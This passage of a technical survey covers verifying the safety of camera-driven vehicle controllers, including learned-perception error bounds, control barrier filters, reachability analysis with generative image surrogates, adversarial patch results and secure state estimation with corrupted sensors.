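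The paper's positive result uses Nadaraya–Watson regression, a simple perception method that averages the recorded positions of the training images most similar to the new one. During training, a second, noisy sensor supplies the positions and a controller drives the vehicle evenly over the region. If the relation between position and image is smooth enough in both directions, a single limit on the error holds throughout the region with high probability. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the paper's bound on the loss of control performance is proportional to n^(−1/(p + 4)), where n is the number of training images and p is the number of quantities to be perceived. Halving the bound therefore takes 32 times as many images for one quantity, 64 times for two and 1,024 times for the six that describe a camera's position and orientation. These figures are for an upper bound, so a method that exploits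 more of the structure of images might need far fewer.

The training region must also extend beyond the planned path by at least g times the error limit. For example, if g is 1, the error limit is 0.40 m, and the path stays within 2 m of the origin, then the training region must reach at least 2.4 m from the origin. This condition handles the circularity in the same way as the 2019 theorem.

In simulation, Dean and Recht trained a drone with a downward-facing camera on circles with radii between 35 and 45 m. It followed an ellipse with semi-axes of 38 and 40 m. When they reduced the shorter semi-axis to 32 m, part of the path lay outside the training region. The errors grew until the drone left the region altogether, and it did not recover even though perception briefly worked again. A simulated car failed on a path through well-sampled positions because the training images covered too few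 heading angles at each position. A mapping method that kept adding images to its database as the car drove did not have this problem.

Neither guarantee depends on how often the vehicle visits each state, so both still hold if the controller changes, unlike a conformal limit, as long as the vehicle stays in the region. But both papers treat the image as a function of the vehicle's state alone in their main analysis. A shadow that moves during the day adds another variable, and the engineer has to sample it too or bound its effect separately.

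### Steering with a bounded estimate

Once the estimation error is bounded, a safety filter can use the bound to decide when to override the controller. One common design uses a *control barrier function*, a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero on its edge. The filter limits how fast h can decrease, and this limit falls to zero at the edge.

Suppose the controller sets the sideways speed u directly and the position x must stay below 1.5 m. With h = 1.5 − x and a rate of 1 per second, the condition is u ≤ 1.5 − x. At 1.0 m the vehicle may move outwards at up to 0.5 m/s, and at 1.5 m it may not move outwards. If the filter has only an estimate x̂ with an error of up to 0.40 m, it must allow for a true position of x̂ + 0.40, so the condition becomes u ≤ 1.1 − x̂. With an estimate of 1.3 m, the filter forces the vehicle back at 0.2 m/s or more, even though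 the true position might be only 0.9 m.

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) extended this to nonlinear systems. Its condition subtracts a safety margin equal to the error limit times A + B|u|, where u is the command and A and B reflect how quickly the terms of the barrier condition vary with the state. The margin grows with the size of the command because an error in the state also causes an error in the predicted effect of steering. At each moment, the filter finds the commands that satisfy the condition and applies the one closest to the controller's. Finding this command is a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve quickly.

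If the error limit is too large, no command may satisfy the condition. The paper gives a formula for a small enough error at each state, which an engineer can use as an accuracy requirement before training the network. Training data should be denser at states where this requirement is stricter. In the paper's model of learning error, the distance to nearby training points uses up part of the allowed error, and the number of those points needed grows as the inverse square of what is left.

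In a simulation of a Segway balancing using a fixed camera, an ordinary barrier filter let the pitch leave its safe range, while the measurement-robust filter kept it inside. This result supports the design but doesn't verify the guarantee. Dean, Taylor and colleagues set the error limit to 0.2, but the largest error in the safe run was 0.201, so strictly the theorem did not cover that run. They also estimated the constants in the margin from a grid of sample points, which can miss the steepest slope.

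Later papers relax some of the original theorem's requirements. The theorem puts no limit on the size of the command, but real actuators have one. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) handles limited commands by shrinking the safe set so that an estimate inside the smaller set implies a safe true state, and proves that a permitted command can keep the estimate there. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) adds robustness terms to the barrier condition that keep the original set safe for small errors. Larger terms tolerate larger errors but make the command fluctuate sharply with tiny changes in the estimate. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) adjusts those terms while the vehicle moves. These methods still need a limit on the perception error. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*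 (2026) assumes a known limit and suggests obtaining it from known properties of the estimator or from verification tools. According to *ATOM-CBF* (2025), the measurement-robust method covers static, bounded errors, so images unlike the training data remain a separate problem.

Sun and colleagues obtained the limit from data, using the 95% ellipsoid from their Gaussian process, and required the barrier condition to hold for every state in it. They trained two small neural networks together, one as the controller and one as the barrier function, with a penalty wherever a sampled state violated the condition. When an ellipsoid was too large for any command to satisfy the condition, the algorithm collected more perception data there and tried again. This concentrated the sampling on states near the edge of the safe region, where accuracy matters most. In a CARLA lane-keeping test, a controller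 trained as if perception were exact left the lane in 61% of ten-second runs from difficult starting positions. Sun and colleagues report that controllers trained with the ellipsoids kept the vehicle safe.

The safety theorem of Sun and colleagues requires the ellipsoid to contain the true state every time and the barrier condition to hold everywhere. But the 95% applies to each state separately, and training checks the barrier condition only at sampled points. They acknowledge the first problem and say that a guarantee for whole trajectories needs further theory.

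### Verifying the network at every frame

Barrier filters can use an error limit that varies with the image, but none of these methods computes how far an attack could have moved the output for the image that has just arrived. GUARDIAN, by Rober and colleagues, computes this at every step. It uses CROWN, which encloses the network's output between two linear functions of the pixels, to bound that output over all images within ε of the one received. It then widens the bounds by the ordinary perception error to get a box that must contain the true state.

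To decide whether a command is safe, GUARDIAN uses a table computed in advance by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method that treats steering as a game against the disturbance. For a taxiing aircraft, the table can start with the distance from each state to the runway edge, counted as negative off the runway. The computation then repeatedly replaces each entry by

the smaller of the distance now and the max over commands of the min over disturbances of the entry for the next state.

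Once the entries stop changing, a state with a non-negative entry is recoverable, meaning some way of steering keeps the aircraft on the runway forever against every allowed disturbance. The filter checks the controller's command against every state in the box. If the next state is recoverable in all cases, the command goes through. Otherwise, the filter applies the command whose worst outcome over the box is best.

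The guarantee that a recoverable aircraft stays recoverable depends on two assumptions besides the error limits. First, near the edge of the recoverable set, one direction of steering must improve safety for all the nearby states that the box might contain. An engineer can check this in advance. Second, whenever the filter intervenes, the box must be small enough that every state in it is either in such a neighbourhood or so far inside the recoverable set that no command could make the next state unrecoverable. If the box stretched from one edge of the runway to the other, the aircraft might need to turn left or right, and no single command would be correct in both cases. The software must check the second assumption at every step, because the size of the box depends on the image.

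Under these assumptions, a command can be guaranteed to help even when the box extends beyond the runway, so that some states in it are already unsafe and no command has an acceptable worst case. The true state is still recoverable, and if a right turn helps every state near that edge, a full right turn must help the true one.

This happened in the taxiing experiment, under the same attack (ε = 0.021) that took the unfiltered aircraft off the runway. With the filter, the aircraft started from the same point and stayed on the runway. Between 233 and 236 m along the runway, the box extended beyond the edge, and the filter applied the maximum right turn of 12°. The computation took 0.032 s per step on a desktop computer, within the 0.1 s available.

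Rober and colleagues also simulated 100,000 sample trajectories under the same commands, and none left the runway. They drew the disturbances at random and moved each simulated state back into the box whenever it fell outside. The simulations therefore support the claim that the commands are safe for states in the box, but they don't test whether the box always contains the true state, which depends on the verifier and the assumed limits.

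In another experiment, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks, with errors of up to 0.05 m in each distance. When three of the landmarks lay roughly along a diagonal, an attack could move the estimate much further in some places than in others. Where it could move the estimate further, the boxes were larger and the filter intervened earlier. A single V for the whole area would have made the filter equally cautious everywhere.

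Rober and colleagues compared GUARDIAN with three barrier methods on a system with one state variable, where measurement errors had much more effect near one edge than near the other. At ε = 0.1, two of the barrier methods were more conservative than GUARDIAN, and the adaptive one let the system leave the safe set. At ε = 0.2, the measurement-robust method could no longer find a command, while GUARDIAN kept the system safe. The comparison is informative about large errors, but it covers only one small system, and the barrier methods were not designed for attacks.

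GUARDIAN also computes each box from the latest image alone. A set-membership estimator would intersect that box with the states reachable from the previous box, which would make the second assumption easier to meet. This could help when one image produces an unusually large box and the images before and after it produce small ones. It could not remove a steady error of V, as the two runs 0.80 m apart show.

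GUARDIAN's main limitations come from its assumptions. The designer has to know ε, and either a stronger attack or an unfamiliar scene that breaks the calibrated limit on ordinary error can put the true state outside the box without warning. The proof covers only one control input. The landmark experiment had two, but Rober and colleagues could split the system into two independent parts with one input each, which is not possible for every vehicle. The table normally needs a grid over all the state variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million entries and six need a trillion.

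The taxiing experiment also used a generous safe region, the full 20 m width of the runway. In the 3 m corridor that Boeing required, a box of the same size is far more likely to include states near both edges, which violates the second assumption. Meeting Boeing's requirement would therefore probably take a network with much tighter certified bounds, even if the filter stayed the same.

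## Can the loop from camera image to vehicle motion be verified?

For a few small simulated systems, software can now prove before deployment that a camera-driven controller stays safe for a whole run. Most of these proofs replace the camera with a *surrogate*, a trained model that generates the images, so they apply to the real vehicle only to the extent that the surrogate reproduces what the camera would record. GUARDIAN avoids this problem by checking the images as they arrive, but the engineer learns only during the run whether its assumptions hold.

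Verification must cover the whole sequence of images and steering commands, because perception errors affect how the vehicle moves, and its new position determines the next image. A bound for one image is not enough to show whether an aircraft can ever drift to a position where its network fails.

### Reachable sets

The *reachable set* R(k) contains every state the system could be in after k steps. Write P(x, e) for the image that the camera records in state x under conditions e, such as the lighting. Write C for the perception network and controller together, and f for the dynamics. Then

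R(k+1) = all values of f(x, C(P(x, e))) for x in R(k) and e in E,

where E is the set of allowed conditions. The system is safe if no R(k) contains an unsafe state. *Forward analysis* starts from the initial states and computes these sets in order. *Backward analysis* starts from the unsafe states and finds every state that could lead to one, so any initial state outside the result is safe.

As in set-membership estimation, the software encloses each exact set in a larger, simpler one. If the enclosures contain no unsafe states, the proof is valid. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the vehicle may be unable to reach any of the unsafe states in the enclosures.

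The overestimate can grow quickly. Suppose the controller halves the vehicle's sideways offset x at each step, so x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) with u(k) = −0.5x(k). If x starts between −1 and 1 m, its true range after one step is −0.5 to 0.5 m. Software that keeps only the separate ranges of x and u has to allow for x = 1 with u = 0.5, even though the controller would give u = −0.5 there, so it computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 m. After ten steps the computed range is about ±58 m, while the true range is about ±1 mm.

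Dividing the states into small cells tightens the computed range. If x is between 0.9 and 1.0 m, then u is between −0.50 and −0.45 m, and the computed next range is 0.40 to 0.55 m, which extends only 0.05 m beyond each end of the true range of 0.45 to 0.50 m. As with GUARDIAN's table, however, the number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables.

### A generator in place of the camera

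The formula for R(k+1) requires the set of all images that the camera could record in a given state, which nobody can write down. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN) instead. One network, the generator, produces an image from the aircraft's state and two further numbers called *latent variables*, which represent whatever else changes the image. During training, a second network is trained to distinguish generated images from recorded ones, and the generator is trained to produce images that the second network classifies as recorded.

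Joining the generator to TaxiNet's perception network gives a single network that takes four inputs instead of 128 pixels. The vague requirement "safe for every image that looks like this runway" becomes "safe for every image that this generator can produce", which a verifier can check.

Katz and colleagues trained their first image generator on 10,000 flight-simulator images from a 200 m stretch of runway. It was too complex for most verifiers, so they trained a simpler one, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to imitate it. They then divided the states into 16,384 cells and computed the largest and smallest steering angles for each using branch and bound, which splits a problem into smaller ones and bounds each separately. These angles determine which cells the aircraft could enter next. A cell is safe if no sequence of these moves takes the aircraft off the runway.

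The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the 20 m wide runway from any initial sideways position on it, provided the initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is below 10°, the aircraft also reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there. For starting states on the runway, the analysis was inconclusive only near an edge with the nose pointing outwards, where the aircraft probably has no time to turn.

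These results hold only for images that the generator can produce. To measure its coverage, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest image it could generate to each training image. This check showed that an alternative generator produced only views from between the dashes of the centreline, so a proof based on it would have left out much of the runway.

The coverage measure can't detect scenes that are missing from both the generator's images and the training images. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work, so their proof does not cover the dim mornings and moving shadows that caused trouble for TaxiNet in tests by Fremont and colleagues. They also cut the range of each latent variable from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends. Since the latent variables have no physical meaning, nobody can tell which real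 conditions this removed.

### Rounding errors in the proof

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) traces the looseness of this method to two causes. The method loses the relation between the state and the steering command, as in the halving example, and it rounds the reachable set outwards to whole cells after every step.

They address the first problem by analysing the generator, perception network, controller and dynamics as one function. Adding the dynamics as an extra network layer failed for the taxiing aircraft because its heading depends on the tangent of the steering angle, and the verifier's initial bounds included 90°, where the tangent is infinite. Cai and colleagues therefore used *star sets*, another name for constrained zonotopes, which keep the relation between the network's inputs and outputs.

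*Unrolling* the loop reduces the rounding by computing two or three steps at once and rounding only at the end. Starting from one cell, the original method gave 55 cells that the aircraft might occupy after two steps. Keeping the relation between state and steering reduced this to 40, and unrolling reduced it to 25. The region near the centreline where the aircraft eventually remains shrank from 661 cells to 240.

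Cai and colleagues also introduced a harder benchmark, in which a car must brake before it hits a stationary vehicle. Distances from 0 to 60 m and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s are divided into 10,000 cells of 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. A convolutional network estimates the distance from a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, and the controller updates the brakes 20 times a second.

When the software rounded after every step, it could not prove any cell safe, not even the one where the car is about 60 m from the obstacle and almost stationary. At 0.3 m/s, the car moves only 1.5 cm per step, but that is enough for its possible positions to overlap the next cell. Rounding then expands those positions to include the whole of that cell and raises the car's maximum possible speed back to 0.3 m/s, although the car has slowed down. After 100 steps, or five seconds, the computed set of positions reaches the obstacle.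 The simulated car loses at least 2.5 m/s every second, so it would stop within 3 cm.

Unrolling two steps verified 384 cells, and unrolling three steps verified 2,669. Simulations found collisions from another 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. With more than three steps, the combined network became too large to analyse in a practical time.

Lowering the control rate from 20 updates a second to 10 cut the undecided share from 38.7% to 7.4%, and lowering it to 5 cut the share to 3.5%. At lower rates the car crosses more of a cell in each step, so rounding matters less. But the controller also got slightly worse, with collisions in 1.7% more cells at 10 updates a second and 4.4% more at 5. An engineer who chose a design only by the size of its verified region would therefore choose a worse controller.

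### A camera model without latent variables

Latent variables also make the bounds looser, because the verifier must allow for every value in their range at every step. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed them in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*. Their surrogate produces exactly one 96 by 96 greyscale image for each state. They trained it to match both the pixels of the recorded image and the command the controller would give for it, since a small visual error can greatly change that command.

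Geng and colleagues tested the method on three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill and swinging a pendulum. On the pole problem, they verified 85% of the cells from which the controller succeeded in simulation, compared with 76% for a GAN surrogate. On the pendulum problem, the figures were 93% and 76%. The comparison on the hill problem is harder to use because Geng and colleagues say that the GAN-based verifier rejected every cell, but the scores in their table fit a verifier that accepted every cell.

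They also used conformal prediction on whole runs to relate the surrogate to the original camera. For each run, they started both versions of the loop from the same random state and took the largest difference between the two trajectories as the score. They then enlarged the final reachable set by the 95% limit on this score.

This step lowered the share of successful cells that could be verified from 96% to 94% on the hill problem, from 93% to 65% for the pendulum, and from 85% to 13% for the pole. The limit for the pole was 0.093, or 5.3° when applied to its angle. The goal was to keep the pole within 12° of vertical, so the surrogate had to keep it within 6.7°. The guarantee is also an average over random starting states, and the "real" camera images in these tests came from the simulator's own renderer.

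In a revised version of their paper, Geng and colleagues measured how much of the excess in the reachable sets came from the image model and the controller's network, and how much from the dynamics. The networks accounted for 67% to 78% on average, depending on the problem. They also added a braking problem with four uncertain quantities: distance, speed, brake strength and basic deceleration. Their best method left 56% of the initial set undecided after 800 seconds, compared with 1% and 4% after 400 seconds for the two problems with only two uncertain quantities.

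A surrogate that generates one image per state suits these simple scenes, where only the state affects the image. On a road, the sun can make two images taken from the same position differ, and a deterministic surrogate cannot represent both.

### A camera model with a sun

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* restores the variation but gives it a physical meaning. In its colour version of the braking benchmark, the only latent variable is the sun's height, from 0 to 90° above the horizon. The state determines the image's geometry, and the sun's height rescales and shifts the image's brightness and colour. An engineer can therefore tell that a proof covers changes in the sun's height but not rain, fog or other traffic. The verifier lets the sun's height change freely from frame to frame, which makes the proof harder than necessary but still valid for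 a steady sun.

The paper's verification procedure tries several methods in turn on each cell. It first simulates thousands of runs to look for a collision. If it finds none, it computes forward reachable sets, dividing the cell further where the bounds are too loose. It then tries unrolling several steps. Finally, it combines forward and backward analysis by computing the forward set up to an intermediate step, before the set becomes too loose, and then working backwards from a collision to show that no state in the set can reach one in the remaining time.

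| Benchmark and method | GPU-hours | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, three-step unrolling | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale, combined procedure | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, combined procedure | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The greyscale result settles every cell that the method of Cai and colleagues left undecided. It uses their published GAN rather than the new surrogate, so the improvement comes from the verification procedure and the extra computation. Backward analysis verified 3,774 cells, forward analysis 2,208, further division 551 and unrolling only 3, for reasons that the paper has not yet established. About 1,030 of the 1,043 GPU-hours went to the previously undecided cells.

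Many cells are falsified, mostly because the simulated car physically cannot stop in time. Even at full braking, it needs 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. No controller could avoid a collision from nearly a third of all combinations of distance and speed.

On colour images, the procedure resolved over 80% of the cells. It had not yet analysed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825, and these may include many of the hardest. On the greyscale benchmark, the first 80% of cells took 160 GPU-hours and the rest took 880. If the colour benchmark follows the same pattern, a complete result will take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

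The colour result also depends on using a convolutional perception network. The network in Cai and colleagues' colour version instead had *attention* layers, in which each part of the image can influence how the network processes every other part. Verifiers cannot bound this operation efficiently. In tests limited to 10 GPU-hours, the procedure verified 120 cells with a convolutional network, 55 with an attention network of similar size and 10 with an attention network of the original size. The large attention network was the most accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 m against 0.38 m for the other two, so an engineer has to choose between accuracy and a feasible proof.

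### From the surrogate to the camera

The colour surrogate has 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the GAN it replaces, and reproduces test images more closely. On a measure of structural similarity, where identical images score 1, the surrogate scored 0.82 and the GAN 0.49. The test somewhat favoured the surrogate, because it received the true height of the sun for each image, while the GAN's latent variables stayed at the middle of their range. The surrogate's training images also came from the same set of simulator runs as the test images, although from different runs.

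*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* acknowledges that no formal guarantee ties the surrogate to the camera. The surrogate's fidelity scores are averages over simulated images, and even a small average error can be large enough to matter. For the taxiing aircraft, the paper's best surrogate had a root-mean-square error of 0.032 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack by Rober and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 0.021 and still took the aircraft off the runway. A surrogate's errors are not chosen to do harm, so they will usually do less than an attack of the same size, but their size alone can't rule out a failure that verification with the surrogate would miss.

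One could close this gap by proving a limit on how far any camera image can be from the nearest surrogate image, then verifying the loop for every image within that distance of a surrogate image. Such a proof would need a mathematical description of the camera and the scene, and the surrogate was used because there was no such description.

The proofs also use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and the paper does not claim that the bounds hold despite rounding errors in the software. This is a much smaller concern than the camera, and more careful arithmetic could remove it.

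### Geometry instead of a trained surrogate

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) analyses scenes simple enough to describe exactly, where the image consists of separate objects, each with its own movement. For a robot arm with two links, the first link rotates about a fixed joint and the second about the end of the first, so the second link's position in the image depends on both angles. Given a range of angles, the method bounds the brightness of every pixel, then the controller's command, and then the next state.

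Limits on individual pixels would not work well here, because rotating the camera slightly can change every pixel. If the limit ε is large enough to allow the rotated image, it also allows a vast number of images that no rotation could produce.

The method avoids this by bounding each pixel with linear functions of the movement. Suppose an object shifts sideways by m pixels, with m between 0 and 0.5. One pixel at its edge brightens from 0 to 0.5 as another darkens from 1 to 0.5, so their values are m and 1 − m. If the network adds them, the result is always 1, but a verifier given only the two separate ranges can bound the sum only between 0.5 and 1.5.

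The software first fits the linear functions to sampled movements. It then bounds how far any movement in the range could violate them and shifts them outwards by that amount, so the bounds also hold between samples. Estornell and colleagues combine the objects into a complete image and use a modified version of CROWN to carry the bounds through the controller. Because the method does not learn the images from data, its reachable sets contain every state that the described scene allows.

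Tests covered the pole, the pendulum and the two-link arm, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. Bounding the image took 4 seconds for the pendulum and 26 seconds for the arm at the highest resolution. The reachable sets remained useful for several steps but grew looser over time, especially for the arm's second link. They also tended to be looser at higher resolutions, though this may partly be due to differences in how the controllers behave, since each resolution had its own trained controller.

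The method requires a scene made up of known objects, with a formula for how each object moves as the state changes. Estornell and colleagues say that the method suits simulated training environments and that real scenes would need further guarantees. A runway seen from a taxiing aircraft might qualify if the markings were the only thing in view, but worn paint, glare and shadows would each need their own formula.

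### Games with the network inside the model

Reachability analysis checks whether any sequence of conditions can make a given controller fail. A designer may instead want the best strategy for a vehicle whose only information comes from an imperfect network. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) models this problem as a game between two players with opposite aims. One player knows the full state, while the other receives only the output of a trained classifier that assigns each state to one of a finite number of categories.

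Suppose a car's network classifies a pedestrian as "near" or "far", and the designer intended the boundary to be at 10 m. If the trained network's boundary is actually at 9 m, it classifies a pedestrian at 9.5 m as "far". An estimator with a fixed error limit allows for the same error everywhere. The game uses the network's actual boundary, so the car's strategy can allow for the mistake where it occurs, and a fully informed opponent can exploit it there.

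The car can't observe the exact position, so its strategy depends on its *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible states. After each report, it rules out the states that the network would have classified differently. To do this, the software computes the *pre-image* of each category, which is the set of states that the network assigns to it. A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, is linear within each of many flat-sided regions, so each pre-image is a collection of polygons or their higher-dimensional equivalents.

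The solution gives the best expected payoff that the less informed player can guarantee against any opponent. The guarantee holds whatever the opponent does, but it averages over chance events, so it doesn't rule out a collision in any particular run. Yan and colleagues apply the method to a vehicle meeting a pedestrian and to a pursuit game. *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2024) uses the same model to choose strategies against a worst-case opponent during play.

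In these games the classifier's input is the state of the environment, such as the players' positions, rather than a camera image. Handling images would require a surrogate in front of the classifier, and the surrogate's latent variables would add dimensions. This could greatly increase the number of linear regions. A single layer of 256 ReLU units can divide a two-variable space into at most 32,897 regions, but adding two latent variables raises that limit to 178 million. Katz and colleagues' simplified generator has four such layers, and the perception network adds more.

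## What happens when the input change lies outside the assumed set?

A guarantee proved for a perturbation set does not apply to inputs outside that set, and for images the usual sets are small. Mądry and colleagues let each colour value change by at most 8 brightness levels, so ε was 8/255, or 0.03 of the range from black to white. If the sun comes out and every value rises by a tenth of that range, the change is more than three times the limit. Rober and colleagues used ε = 0.021 for the taxiing aircraft, so the same brightening is almost five times their limit. The gap is wider in the ℓ2 norm, where the brightening has a norm of 39 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, compared with the radius of 1.16 certified earlier for σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99.

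Raising ε to 0.1 would bring the brightening inside the set, along with every other pattern of that strength. In the earlier weighted sum over 10,000 pixels, half the weights equal 0.01 and half equal −0.01, so brightening every pixel by 0.1 doesn't change the output because the contributions cancel. But the worst pattern in the enlarged set moves the output by 10 m, which makes the certified bound useless on a runway 20 m wide. Smoothing has the same problem. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives an interval that contains the true value of a numerical output however large ε is, but the interval widens with ε and can become so wide that, for example, the vehicle has to stop. When ε is three times the standard deviation of the added noise, the interval runs from the 0.13th to the 99.87th percentile of the noisy outputs.

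An engineer can better describe the brightening with a single parameter, as some verifiers already do for the height of the sun and for geometric changes. Each kind of change then needs its own description, and some are hard to describe. A sticker or a drop of water on the lens affects few pixels but can change them completely. White paper on a black surface changes pixel values by up to 1.0, 32 times the usual ε.

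### Weather, stickers and false readings

Ordinary light and weather can cause a failure, as happened in TaxiNet's simulated runs. Al Makdah and colleagues represent a change in the weather as a new variance for the measurement noise. They point out that their analysis therefore describes the average effect of the change rather than the damage from a single worst-case image.

For stickers, there is also evidence from real objects. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Eykholt and colleagues showed in 2018 that stickers on a stop sign could make a network misread it. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) tested patches against object detectors in unstaffed shops, partly in a physical testbed. Some patches made a detector miss an object, and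 others made it report one that was not there.

Most measurements come from patches added digitally to recorded images. Saxena and colleagues trained two networks to recognise German traffic signs and placed an adversarial patch covering 2.4% of the pixels at a random position. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 76.1% for the smaller network and from 99.2% to 76.6% for the larger one. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports much greater damage on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes compared with 43 in the traffic-sign dataset. An undefended classifier was right on only 14.6% of the attacked images when the patch covered 0.5% of the image, and on none when it covered 2%. These figures count wrong labels, so they are weak evidence of how far a vehicle would move. The OpenPilot simulation, where a patch on the road pushed the car out of its lane, is better evidence of that.

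Training a network to resist small pixel changes is not a reliable defence against any of this, since the review in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* found that such robustness does not carry over to other kinds of perturbation. Even training that resembles the attack may not help. Saxena and colleagues also trained their networks on signs with blacked-out squares, which is close to what a patch does. Under attack and with no other defence, the smaller network's accuracy was 70.0% after this training, compared with 76.1% after normal training. The larger network's accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 76.6%. They trained each network only once, so chance may account for part of both differences.

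Other sensors can produce errors with no useful limit. A laser range finder times a returning pulse, so an attacker who sends a false pulse can produce almost any distance reading within the instrument's range. A compromised data link can deliver any number.

### Recovering the state when some readings can be anything

An estimator can sometimes tolerate errors of any size if they affect only a few sensors. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, consider a linear system in which an attacker controls at most s sensors and can make them report anything. The attacker controls the same sensors throughout, the other sensors are exact, and there is no disturbance to the motion. Fawzi and colleagues found a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering the state. As stated in *Observability Robustness under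 Sensor Failures* (2018), the condition is that the system remains *observable* after the removal of any 2s sensors, meaning that the remaining readings over time still determine the state.

The number is 2s rather than s because the attacked sensors are unknown. Suppose that after removing some 2s sensors, the rest give the same readings for two different states, A and B. Divide the removed sensors into two groups of s. If the true state is A, the attacker can make the first group report the readings for B, and if it is B, the attacker can make the second group report the readings for A. In both cases, the first group's readings match B, the second group's match A, and all the other readings are the same, so no estimator can distinguish the two states.

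The condition is also sufficient. Each explanation of the readings involves at most s corrupted sensors out of p, so any two explanations have at least p − 2s uncorrupted sensors in common. If those sensors determine the state, both explanations must give the same state.

It follows that fewer than half the sensors can be corrupt. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost every choice of the system's matrices allows any number below half, but real vehicles have structure that can lower the limit. Suppose three sensors measure an aircraft's position along the runway and two measure its speed. The system tolerates one corrupt sensor, because any three of the five include a position sensor, and its successive readings also give the speed. It doesn't tolerate two, because removing all three position sensors and one speed sensor leaves no information about position. With n state variables, recording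 for more than n time steps doesn't increase the number of corrupt sensors the system can tolerate.

To recover the state, the estimator searches for the smallest set of corrupt sensors that could explain all the readings. This search is impractical for large systems, so Fawzi and colleagues also propose minimising the total size of the mismatches. This is a convex problem, but the method may tolerate fewer corrupt sensors. They also show that if any controller can stabilise the system despite the attacks, then an estimator can recover the state, so a better controller cannot overcome the basic limit.

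### Three position readings

When all the sensors measure the same position, minimising the sum of the absolute mismatches gives the median. Suppose three sensors measure the aircraft's sideways position. One of them may be corrupted and give any reading, while the other two are accurate to within 0.1 m. If the true position is 0 and the readings are −0.05, 0.08 and 50 m, the average is 16.7 m but the median is 0.08 m.

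The median of three readings is either an honest reading or a corrupt one that lies between two honest ones, so its error is at most 0.1 m whatever the corrupt sensor reports. No rule can guarantee a smaller error, because all three sensors can be off by 0.1 m in the same direction. If the scalar filter uses the median as its measurement, with V = 0.10 m, K = 1 and a motion disturbance of at most 0.02 m per step, the estimation error stays within 0.12 m. This bound holds even if a different sensor is corrupt at each step, because each median uses only the readings from that step.

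The guarantee no longer holds if two of the three sensors are corrupt, because both can report 50 m and make the median 50 m. No other rule would do better in the worst case, because readings of 0, 50 and 50 m could mean that the aircraft is at 0 m with two corrupt sensors or at 50 m with one. Any estimate is wrong by at least 25 m in one of these cases. Tolerating two corrupt sensors requires five sensors in total.

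Noise makes the problem harder when the sensors measure different things, because even uncorrupted readings then differ slightly from any common estimate. For p sensors with s corrupted, Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation*, run a separate Kalman filter for every group of p − s sensors and accept a group if its readings agree with its filter over a long period. Three sensors with one corrupted need three filters, but 20 sensors with nine corrupted need 167,960. The average squared error is close to that of a Kalman filter without the s sensors whose loss would increase its error most, and no estimator can do better. But the result assumes Gaussian noise and holds with high probability for an average over time, so it doesn't bound the error at any one moment.

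*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of learned controllers in mobile-phone networks, reports that Pajic and colleagues extended the recovery guarantee to cover noise and modelling error. It adds that a safety component that relies on the estimate can lose its guarantee abruptly even when the estimate degrades gradually.

### Sensors that fail together

These results depend on the number of corrupt sensors, which makes sense when an attacker has to break into each one separately. But cameras also fail because of what is in front of them. If three cameras face the same part of a runway, a misleading mark there appears in all three images. All three networks can then be wrong by the same large amount without anyone tampering with the equipment. The median is wrong too, and the agreement between the networks makes the error harder to notice.

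Networks that share even a small fraction of their failures can fail together much more often than independent networks would. Suppose each of three networks makes a large error on 1% of frames. If the errors are independent, at least two networks fail together on 0.03% of frames, or about 32 times an hour at 30 frames a second. If a quarter of each network's failures come from scenes on which all three fail, the rate is at least 0.25%, or 270 times an hour.

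Different networks are likely to fail on some of the same inputs. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that an image altered to mislead one network often misleads another that they had trained on different data. An attacker can therefore prepare an attack on a substitute network without access to the real one. The traffic-sign results of Saxena and colleagues show a simpler cause of shared failures. Their larger network has 32 times as many parameters as the smaller one, takes in images with 16 times as many pixels and started from weights trained on ImageNet. Yet a masking defence that needs each network to recognise partly covered signs could certify only 4.8% of the images for the larger network and 1.7% for the smaller. Saxena and colleagues attribute both failures to squares that hide the symbol in the centre of the sign. Once the digits are covered, a limit of 30 looks the same as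 a limit of 80, so a third network with a different design would have the same problem.

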